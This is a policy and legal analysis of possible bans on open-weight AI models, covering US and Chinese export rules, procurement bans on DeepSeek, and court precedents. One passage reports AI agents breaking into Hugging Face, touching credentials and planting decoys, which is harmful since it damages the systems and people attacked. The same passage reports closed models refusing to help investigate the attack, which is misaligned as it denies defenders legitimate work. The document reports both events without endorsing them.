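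Nobody outside Alibaba can run the full version of a model that it keeps on its own servers, but a weakened open model remains available, and users can train it further. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing material on cyberattacks from training was a good compromise between cost and effectiveness but could not eliminate the risk. An attacker would need suitable data and some skill to restore what Tencent or Moonshot removed, which should deter casual users more than well-funded groups.

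### American export rules don't cover published weights

The main US export rules, the Export Administration Regulations, exclude unclassified technology and software that is "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a file on an open website is enough. An American developer therefore doesn't need an export licence to put weights on Hugging Face for everyone, even though people in China can download them. A model whose licence restricts redistribution might not count as published, but the Commerce Department has not raised this as a problem.

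The government kept to this approach in its first export control specifically for model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration added an entry to the export control list, ECCN 4E091, that required a licence to export the weights of some closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in China's draft. The US rule exempted open weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, presumably because there is little point in restricting an ability that anyone can download. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it.

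The two governments have since taken almost opposite approaches. In June 2026 the Commerce Department treated a foreigner's use of Claude Fable 5 on Anthropic's servers as an export, while published weights stayed outside its rules. China's ministry proposes to require a licence to publish the weights of a model like K3, but would not restrict use through an API. China's approach is more relevant to a government worried about losing control, since a company can later cut off an API customer but not someone who has downloaded the weights.

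The US exclusion has exceptions, including one for files used to make guns. In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group, posted files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol. The State Department, which then controlled gun exports, told the group to take them down, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times. After years of litigation, the government moved control of most gun exports to the Commerce Department in March 2020, but a federal court kept the gun files under the State Department until an appeals court lifted the order in 2021. Commerce's normal rules would have let anyone publish the files, so the department had added an exception. It now requires a licence to post online any file that a printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun, or its frame or receiver.

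Commerce made that change by regulation, without a new act of Congress. It could in principle write a similar exception for weights above some level of capability, though a developer would probably challenge it on free-speech grounds. A gun file is also much easier to define than a level of capability. An official can check whether a file produces a working receiver, but would need extensive testing to find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's network.

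The US rule on encryption is a milder precedent. For years, Americans who published encryption source code had to email the government its web address, which freed the code from export controls. Since 2021, only non-standard encryption has required the email. China's registration system is closer to the encryption rule than to the gun rule, at least as officials have run it so far.

### Where export controls can still work

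In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Khawam begins with the June order to Anthropic, whose models were still on servers the company controlled.

On this reasoning, a government can first usefully intervene when the developer is deciding whether to publish, because a single refusal can then keep the whole file private. After publication, the government has to target something else that is scarce and held by identifiable parties, such as advanced chips or large hosted services. Requiring an export licence for the weights would by then achieve almost nothing.

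Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* is more sceptical, even of controls applied before publication. It argues that developers would have to check who their users were, which would destroy open access, and that determined foreigners would still get the weights through theft or intermediaries. Export controls also do nothing about misuse at home. The first objection seems the strongest. Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill, for example, would ban exports of AI models to China, including open-source ones, but a developer that publishes weights openly cannot reliably keep them out of China.

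Its alternative is to assess each model's risk and decide how to release it on that basis. Developers could publish most models freely and give a dangerous one, such as a model that could design biological weapons, only to vetted researchers. This still amounts to a publication ban on the dangerous model, but it is a much narrower ban. Developers wouldn't have to ask where each user lives, but they would need good tests and somebody independent to run them.

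### Developers elsewhere may publish instead

The main limit on any national rule is that it binds only the developers the government can reach. If one country's companies stop publishing, users can switch to models from another country. How much this weakens the rule depends on which country imposes it.

A US ban would remove the open models of Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. These are useful, but the strongest open models are mostly Chinese, so the ban would barely reduce what an attacker could download. It would probably also push some American companies towards Chinese weights.

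A Chinese ban would have much more effect, because the leading developers of open models are currently Chinese. Other developers would try to fill the gap. In March 2026 Nvidia formed a coalition with Mistral, Perplexity, Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab to build advanced open models, and it has since backed Poolside. But these groups would have to match the Chinese models and then be willing to publish the result. Depending on how quickly they caught up, the ban might delay the best open models by a few months to more than a year.

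Delaying publication by even a few months could help with some dangers. If developers waited six months to publish a model that could find a new class of software weakness, defenders could use closed models to find and fix many of those weaknesses first. The delay would help less against biological weapons, because laboratories and public health systems can't fix their weaknesses with a software update.

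Beijing has good reasons not to go that far. Open weights have won Chinese companies users and trust around the world, as ChinaTalk points out, and a ban would hand much of that to their competitors. China's government is the best placed to restrict open models, but its companies would also lose the most from restrictions, which helps explain why the draft makes publishing so easy.

If China and the United States both restricted publication, far fewer developers could replace the withheld models. Companies or institutes in France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates publish models, but none has matched the best Chinese ones. Even a joint rule would need regular revision. Judging by GLM-5.4, a limit of two trillion parameters may already miss some of the models it was meant to catch, and a developer outside both countries would need less and less computing to build such a model.

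## Can a country ban weights published abroad?

The US government can't order Moonshot not to publish a model, because the company is in Beijing, but it can forbid people and organisations in the United States to download, host or run the weights. Such a ban gets harder to enforce as it covers more people, because an agency can check its own laptops but not every computer in the country. American bans on Chinese models have so far applied only to government equipment and to contractors' work for the government.

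### Government devices and networks

The Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. The model alarmed American officials because it performed nearly as well as the best US models at a fraction of the cost. The Pentagon's IT agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January, and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also barred it from government devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. Texas, New York and Virginia imposed similar bans within weeks.

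Virginia's executive order covers state laptops, contractors who use state equipment, and anyone on a state-run wireless network, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). A visitor to a state office would break the rule by downloading DeepSeek over the office Wi-Fi, but could lawfully download it over a mobile connection. Legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that would also keep other Chinese models off state devices.

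These early measures responded mainly to DeepSeek's app and website, which send users' prompts to servers in China. A copy of the weights on an agency's own server sends no data to DeepSeek. One Senate bill covers the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. Under that wording, an agency could probably have kept the weights.

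Congress has not enacted that bill, but it banned DeepSeek and High-Flyer at the Pentagon through the annual defence act, according to Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei's AI Chips* (2026). President Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

For civilian agencies, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used a 2018 law that lets it exclude risky suppliers from government purchases. On 24 July 2026 its secretary, Markwayne Mullin, signed an order telling agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and to immediately remove its products and any third-party tools built on them. Agencies had 60 days to request exceptions, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*. DHS did not make the order public until 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek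 AI Products*, and by then the 60 days had passed.

DHS mostly objects to where the data goes. It cites DeepSeek's storage of prompts in China, its collection of personal details when people sign up, and weaknesses in its iPhone app. None of this applies to weights an agency runs on its own machines. But DHS also warns that the models can produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content, which a local copy can do too. The order's wording on third-party tools also seems broad enough to cover American software built on the weights.

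But the DeepSeek order names only one developer and its affiliates, so it doesn't cover Alibaba. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* cites a September 2026 Reuters report that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI systems from foreign adversaries. A federal council that reviews supply-chain risks would identify those systems. SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies* mentions exceptions for research and counterterrorism, and MeriTalk reported that agencies would need approval from Congress and the White House budget office. Congress hasn't passed the bill, and two House committees were still recommending a government-wide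 ban in November 2026.

### Government contractors

The DHS order also binds companies that work for civilian agencies. The law firm Wiley sets out their duties in *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (Legal 500, 2026). Companies whose contracts contain the relevant clause must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors supplied DeepSeek products to the government or used them while doing the work. They have three business days to report any such supply or use they find. They also can't use DeepSeek in civilian agency contracts in future.

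The order applies well beyond what the government installs on its own computers. A software company that used a DeepSeek coding assistant to write a website for the Treasury would have to report that use, even if the finished website contained no AI. The company could still use the assistant on work for a bank, because the order doesn't cover purely commercial work. Some contractors will probably drop DeepSeek altogether, because that is simpler than keeping two sets of tools and proving that nobody mixed them up.

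Finding the model can be difficult. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee investigated three American companies that use Chinese models: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Anysphere had built its own coding model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which customers couldn't tell from the name.

The committees' report, published on 20 November, recommends extending the federal ban on DeepSeek to all models developed in China, both in government systems and in work under federal contracts. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the report also recommends removing Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and barring the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them. The infrastructure recommendation would apply to private companies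 without government contracts, such as a power company using a Chinese model to help run the grid.

### All companies

As of December 2026, no general federal rule bars American companies from running Chinese weights. The Commerce Department has powers it might use to impose one, and it has already used them against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky.

Kaspersky first faced a ban on government use, like DeepSeek's. In 2017 DHS told federal agencies to stop using its software, and the 2018 law behind the DeepSeek order grew out of that directive, as Mayer Brown (2025) explains. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its software to anyone in the United States. It relied on a 2019 executive order that lets it block transactions in information technology from companies under the jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", such as Russia or China, if it finds an unacceptable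 risk to national security.

Kaspersky had to stop new sales on 20 July 2024 and stop sending updates to US customers on 29 September, and it closed its US business. The US Commerce Department didn't penalise people who kept the program, and had little need to, because antivirus software soon becomes useless without information about new viruses.

The same order against Moonshot would end its API sales in the United States, but K3's weights would work as well as before because they don't depend on updates. To block the weights, Commerce would have to go further than it did with Kaspersky and forbid companies to use them or serve them to others. The 2019 order mentions the installation and use of foreign technology as well as its purchase, so the department could try this, but the courts would have to decide whether its power extends to a file that anyone may download for free.

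Commerce has also used these powers against a whole category of products. In January 2025 it banned certain Chinese and Russian software in internet-connected cars, starting with the 2027 model year. The rule covers software inside other companies' products, as a ban on Chinese weights would also have to. But Commerce exempted most open-source software whose full source code anyone can use, change and redistribute. Few open-weight models would clearly meet that definition, because their developers usually don't release the training code. A rule on AI models would need its own definition anyway, which would have to settle whether it covers American products built on Chinese models, such as Composer 2.

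### Everyone

Senator Josh Hawley introduced a much broader bill on 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. It would ban exports to China and also imports of Chinese AI technology. TechInformed (2025) reads the import ban as covering downloads of models such as R1, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison and fines of up to $1 million for individuals and $100 million for companies. According to AGORA's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), the bill would also prohibit joint research with many Chinese organisations and restrict investment in them.

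In *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), published by his office, Senator Josh Hawley argues that money and data flowing into Chinese AI will eventually help China against the United States. That argument applies better to DeepSeek's paid API than to its weights. An American who downloads R1 and runs it at home sends DeepSeek no money or data, although wide use helps the company's reputation.

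The bill has not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Hawley reintroduces it. It would be very hard to enforce against individuals, who could avoid American sites by using ModelScope or a torrent. Investigators would mostly catch people who used a banned model openly, such as academics who named Qwen in a paper or start-ups that advertised a service built on it. An import offence would do little to deter criminals who already risk prison for ransomware.

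### What an Entity List entry forbids

Officials have most often threatened Chinese labs with the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to which exports need a licence. A listing restricts what others may supply to the company. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that a listed company typically can't obtain products covered by US export rules without a licence, which Commerce refuses by default. If Commerce listed Moonshot, for example, an American supplier would need a licence to send it controlled chips or software.

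A listing doesn't forbid Americans to buy from the company or download its weights, because those are imports. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported that listing Chinese labs would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license", but that is legally wrong for weights that are already public.

It may be a fair guess at how companies would react. A bank's lawyers might tell its engineers to avoid anything from a listed company, both to protect the bank's reputation and in case sanctions followed. Working closely with the developer would also become riskier. An American company that sent Moonshot unpublished code to get help with K3 might need a licence, but one that only ran K3 would not.

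The US Commerce Department put Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025, but the company has continued to publish its GLM models. In September 2026, an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks at about the level of Claude Mythos Preview. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the National Institute of Standards and Technology called it the open-weight model most capable of hacking so far. The listing may have made chips harder for Zhipu to get, but it didn't stop Americans from getting the company's weights.

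### How Washington considered a ban and held back

The Trump administration considered four wider measures in 2025. According to Axios, the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI labs to the Entity List and drafted rules against Chinese open-source models under its supply-chain powers. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public warning about Chinese labs, and the White House considered an order making American hosts of Chinese models liable for security breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation stopped all four.

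Relations with Beijing also played a part. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the previous year an interagency committee had approved listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) recounts that the administration held off to avoid raising tensions with China. A trade dispute could quickly remove this diplomatic reason for waiting, but the worry about innovation would remain as long as American companies rely on Chinese models.

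Moonshot's announcement of K3 on 16 July 2026 revived the idea of a ban. Some officials who had opposed restrictions had left by then, including White House adviser Sriram Krishnan. Within about a week, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of American ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table".

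Moonshot attributes K3's gains to changes in its architecture and denies that they came from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, also doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance, according to Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026).

The administration distinguished the alleged copying from open weights in general, which it continued to support. K3's hacking ability gave the administration little reason to single out the model that week. A joint US and British evaluation had just found K3 significantly worse at cyberattacks than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

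Some observers expected tougher action than the US government has taken. On 12 July Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, predicted that the government would most likely ban or indefinitely delay open models well above GLM-5.2's level, probably within six months. On 24 July Uren thought new Entity List entries seemed certain. But Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in mid-October that the government had listed no Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. By early December the government still hadn't restricted private use of Chinese open-weight models, though Lambert's six months had a few weeks left.

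The government has instead tried to make Chinese models less attractive. In September three security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese developers, including Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, of large-scale distillation. In November Reuters reported that officials had discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Airbnb said that it mostly uses American models and runs its few Chinese ones through approved US providers.

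Pressure of this kind may already be working. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reported that Cursor told the House committees it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". But Cursor has an in-house alternative and a commercial reason to use it, because SpaceX, which bought the company in August, makes the Grok models, and Cursor has helped to train them. Switching would be more expensive for a start-up without its own model.

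Congress is now concentrating on chips. On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). None of the three would ban the use of Chinese weights. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so the Republican chairmen behind the November report will lose their committees. A procurement ban could survive the change, because Democrats co-sponsored the 2025 bill.

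### Market share and misuse

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, argues that a ban on corporate use and hosting would work even if people kept downloading the weights. Large companies have lawyers, auditors and a lot to lose, so most would comply. Inference providers advertise the models they serve, which makes violations easy to spot. Since K3 needs a data-centre server, most people who wanted to use it would have no practical way to do so within the country.

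Such a ban would affect a large market. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of American token requests on the OpenRouter marketplace in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers aren't representative of all companies, and the figure excludes models that companies run on their own servers. A ban could probably remove most of this OpenRouter traffic within months.

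Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a July 2026 statement that the company has never advocated a ban on open weights. One of his two main fears is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. He argues that banning American companies from using Chinese weights wouldn't prevent this, and that the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret and never publishes.

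Amodei also fears that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, a risk that open weights may increase. But legitimate US businesses are unlikely to carry out such attacks, so a ban on business use wouldn't stop the attackers.

The break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026 support this. According to public reports that the House committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. An American ban on corporate use would not have affected an attacker running the model elsewhere. It might hinder an unskilled attacker who relied on renting a Chinese model from an American provider. But foreign providers would still offer one, and they might be less willing to share their records with American investigators.

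Mollick and Amodei can therefore both be right. A ban could nearly eliminate Chinese models from American business while leaving the number of attacks about the same. Which measure to use depends on the government's aim. The House committees worry largely about dependence on China, so market share is a reasonable measure for them. A ban would also deny a developer some of the reward for copying American models, if it had copied them. But it would be a poor response to hacking, which officials often mention alongside these concerns.

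A ban on cheap competitors would probably increase Anthropic's sales, which makes Amodei's opposition to one more credible. But he prefers tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, and these measures would also hold back Chinese competitors. Lambert had argued earlier that month that Anthropic's campaign against distillation amounted to asking for a ban on nearly all Chinese open models. Amodei rejects that reading in his statement, although a strict enough policy on distillation could have a similar effect.

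Lambert himself objects that if China permits a model that the United States bans, an attacker can still easily get it, and developers outside the United States will continue to build on it. Lambert thinks only a global agreement could limit open models.

This weakens the case for a ban even if market share is the goal. Chinese models would lose American customers but keep those elsewhere, while American companies would pay more than their foreign competitors. The House committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an API. That extreme case leaves out the cost of self-hosting, but much smaller differences matter to a start-up. According to the Atlantic Council, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies in July cited a survey in which nearly half the founders who responded used open-weight models in their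 products.

The committees reply that waiting would cost more later. They compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American phone companies kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012. Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The committees point out that models are harder to trace than radio equipment, but models are also much easier to replace, since no hardware has to be swapped out. The committees say replacing a model can take months of work. The comparison supports keeping records of where companies use Chinese models more clearly than it supports banning them now.

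Some proposals are narrower than a ban. Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, proposes that the government prosecute fraud and theft of trade secrets and decline to buy particular models, but still let private companies run public weights. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) also opposes both a general ban and ignoring the risks.

### The cost to defenders

A use ban would also apply to companies that use Chinese models to defend themselves. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with leading closed models, which meant showing them the commands and code the agents had used. The models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone preparing one.

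Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, as Uren describes. It used the model to go through a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the order of the attack, work out which passwords and keys the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The company said this took hours rather than the usual days. It also didn't have to send sensitive data to another company.

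Z.ai was already on the Entity List, but Hugging Face's use of its weights was legal because Hugging Face had only downloaded them. The kind of ban Mollick describes would have made that use illegal unless the law contained an exception for security work. The attackers were agents built on American closed models, which a ban on Chinese weights wouldn't have affected.

This is only one incident, and defenders may have other options next time. Anthropic and OpenAI run programmes that give selected security companies access to their strongest cyber models. A victim that could join one within an hour of discovering an attack would need GLM less. American open-weight models, though weaker, could also do some of the work. A government that wanted a ban could reduce the harm to defenders by arranging fast access to closed models before the ban and exempting investigators from it.

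Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the industry letter of 24 July, argues more generally that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Amodei agrees with much of the letter but doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that in biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years. The Hugging Face case is good evidence that open models can help defend computer networks, but it has little bearing on biological attacks.

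## Would a ban survive in US courts?

No US court has ruled on a law that forbids publishing, downloading or hosting model weights, so lawyers have to reason from cases about encryption programs, DVD copying and TikTok. Their answer depends a good deal on who imposes the ban and how.

Moonshot would have a weak claim under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under it. American companies and users do have such rights. In 1965 the Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office in writing to deliver communist literature from abroad. So Hugging Face or a university lab that uses Qwen could challenge a ban on Chinese weights if weights count as speech.

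### Is a file of numbers speech?

In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it online. The rules required him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence first, as SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026) recounts.

Bernstein sued, and in May 1999 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one in his favour. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, much as mathematicians use equations. The government objected that code also operates a machine, but the majority thought this practical function didn't cancel the code's protection. It kept the ruling narrow, saying that much software is surely not expressive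 and taking no position on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

Bernstein's case is a weak precedent for treating code as speech, though people often cite it as proof. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the case ended without a final ruling on appeal. That leaves mainly the trial court's 1997 decision, which binds no other court and is summarised in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

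The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still good law in its part of the Midwest and South. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on his course website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed book chapter that contained such code but told him an electronic version would need a licence. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. It sent the question of whether the export rules were lawful back to the trial court, which would have to weigh national security and what the code could do.

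The third case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, went better for the side that wanted a ban. Film studios sued Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, for posting DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs so that people could copy them. In 2001 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, agreed that code can be speech. Unlike a recipe, though, a program can work without anyone reading it. The court found that federal copyright law restricted DeCSS because of what it made a computer do, regardless of what it might also teach a programmer, and upheld an order forbidding Corley to post or knowingly link to the program. The trial judge had issued the order despite worrying that it might be pointless because DeCSS was already widely available online.

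Weights look more like object code than source code. K3 is more than a terabyte of numbers, and nobody can learn about hacking by reading them. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues on this basis that weights are mainly instructions for machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also concludes that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, though it probably does protect a model's algorithms. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a law can restrict weights because of the dangerous things they enable, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code.

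Another essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models have a clear claim to count as "pure speech" themselves because they are models of expressive activity. It also helps this side that researchers do study weights to find out how a model works, and publish them so that others can check and build on their results. A 2011 Supreme Court ruling can also be cited for this view. The Court struck down limits on selling data about doctors' prescriptions, treating the sharing of information as speech even when the information was dry commercial data.

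Rozenshtein's description of weights seems more accurate, but a court could accept it and still treat publishing them as partly speech, as the Second Circuit did with DeCSS. The outcome would then depend on how strictly the court examined the government's reasons. If a law restricts speech because of its content, courts apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government must show a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means. If the law is aimed at something else and only incidentally affects speech, courts apply intermediate scrutiny. Many laws pass this test, which requires the government to have a substantial reason and not burden much more speech than necessary.

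How strictly a court reviews a ban would depend largely on the reasons officials give for it. A ban on weights that can produce working cyberattacks would probably get intermediate scrutiny, because it concerns what the model can do, while a ban on Chinese models because they repeat Beijing's views on Taiwan would probably get strict scrutiny. Officials have mixed the two kinds of reason, as in the DHS order against DeepSeek, which cites both weak security and biased content. That poses little legal risk in a rule about government computers, but it could lead a court to strike down a rule that applied to everyone.

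Even under the easier test, the government must show that the harms are real and that its rule will alleviate them "in a direct and material way", as the Sixth Circuit said, quoting the Supreme Court. That is hard to show for a ban on a model already in circulation. If criminals abroad can keep using K3, a judge may ask how stopping an American hospital from running it will reduce attacks on hospitals. The government could cite the DeCSS case and argue that a partial remedy is better than none. A limit on future releases would be easier to defend, because one company would still have the only copy.

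### Why a licence is harder to defend than a penalty

A government can punish someone after they publish, or it can require them to get permission first. American courts call the second approach a prior restraint and presume it is unconstitutional, because an official can suppress speech by refusing or delaying permission, and people may censor themselves to stay on good terms with the licensing office.

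Bernstein won in 1999 mainly on this ground. The Commerce Department could refuse a licence whenever it thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and the rules gave no more specific guidance. Officials had to decide within 90 days or refer the application to the president, but after a referral there was no deadline. An applicant who lost couldn't go to court.

The judges measured these rules against *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. Under *Freedman*, the censor must decide within a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review the decision quickly, and the censor must be the party that goes to court and proves its case. Judges disagree about whether the last requirement applies to every licensing scheme.

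Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing scheme for them should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible, because if Congress leaves the protections out, a court that later decides weights are speech could strike down the whole scheme, perhaps in the middle of a dispute over a dangerous model. Including them would do little harm beyond slowing the government somewhat, even if weights turn out not to be speech.

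A law that followed *Freedman* might, for example, define the dangerous capabilities, give an agency 60 days to test a model for them, and then let the developer publish unless the agency had persuaded a judge to block the release. An American copy of China's draft controls would fare worse, because the draft's vague top-ten condition is close to the open-ended discretion that the judges objected to in Bernstein's case.

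*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* suggests borrowing from how federal agencies certify aircraft, approve drugs in stages and license nuclear plants. Those systems are good templates for testing but less helpful for setting deadlines, because regulators can take years to review a drug, and certifying an aircraft doesn't raise the free-speech objections that restricting model weights might.

National security rarely justifies a prior restraint. When the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, two justices whose votes decided the case wanted proof of direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country. In 1979 a judge did stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. A ban on releasing a model might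 meet the 1971 standard if the model reliably helped people make a pandemic virus, but probably not if it was merely better than last year's at finding software bugs.

### Emergency powers and the TikTok cases

Even if the courts decide that weights aren't speech, the president would still need a law that authorises a ban. The obvious candidate is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, counted 69 emergencies declared under it by January 2024, of which 39 were still in force. Most US sanctions rest on it, and so does the 2019 executive order that the Commerce Department used against Kaspersky.

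But IEEPA contains an exemption for information, which Congress added in 1988 and widened in 1994. The president may not use the act to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials, in any format and whether or not anyone pays for them. The act's examples include publications, films, photographs, tapes, CD-ROMs and news feeds. Americans can therefore buy a novel from a country under sanctions.

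This exemption defeated President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. In August 2020 he used IEEPA to order a ban on transactions with the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance. The Commerce Department then told app stores to stop offering TikTok, and told other companies that from November they could not host it or carry its traffic. The government argued that it was only regulating business services and that users could say whatever they liked elsewhere.

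In September 2020 Carl Nichols, a federal judge in Washington, blocked the ban on TikTok in app stores hours before it was due to start. He reasoned that shutting off the app would at least indirectly regulate informational materials, because its users exchange films, photographs and news across borders. In October Wendy Beetlestone, a federal judge in Philadelphia, blocked the other restrictions after three TikTok performers sued. President Biden revoked the order behind the restrictions in 2021, before an appeals court could rule.

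It isn't certain that weights qualify as informational materials. With TikTok, those materials were the users' videos, which the app only carried, whereas K3's file would itself have to qualify. A list of trained numbers is information in the everyday sense, and CD-ROMs were a common way to distribute software in 1994. The government would reply that weights are a tool. It has one useful precedent in the case of Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer who went to prison for, among other things, selling Iran software that helped plan chemical plants. In 2011 an appeals court rejected his claim that the software was exempt, relying on a Treasury rule that the exemption covers only materials already finished at the time of the deal.

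That rule would help the government more against Moonshot's API, which generates each answer on request, than against K3, whose weights were complete and identical for everyone when Moonshot posted them. The Amirnazmi court also gave weight to the Treasury's reading of the law, but since 2024 the Supreme Court has told judges to interpret statutes for themselves. So IEEPA seems a fairly good basis for stopping Americans from buying Moonshot's services but a poor one for stopping them from downloading its free weights.

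Congress can avoid this problem by passing a new law, because the exemption limits only what the president does under IEEPA. It did so with TikTok in April 2024, making it unlawful for app stores and internet hosts to distribute or maintain the app after 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold it. Companies that disobeyed faced fines of up to $5,000 for each American user they served, but users could legally keep the app on their phones.

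In *TikTok v. Garland*, decided two days before the deadline, the Supreme Court upheld the act without dissent. It assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and used intermediate scrutiny because the act was about who controlled TikTok, regardless of what its users said. The government's best argument was that China could obtain data on 170 million Americans, and the Court thought this concern alone justified the act. It stressed that its ruling was narrow. After returning to office, Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement.

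The 2024 act would make a good template for a ban on weights, since it puts the duty on a small number of companies that can't easily hide. But it covers applications where users hold accounts and see each other's posts, so it can't simply be extended to K3, which is a file. The reasoning doesn't transfer easily either, because locally run weights send no data to their developer. Congress would need evidence of some other harm, such as hidden flaws in code that Chinese models write or the use of their weights in attacks. It would also have to explain why milder rules, such as mandatory testing or disclosure, wouldn't be enough.

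### The order against Anthropic never reached a ruling

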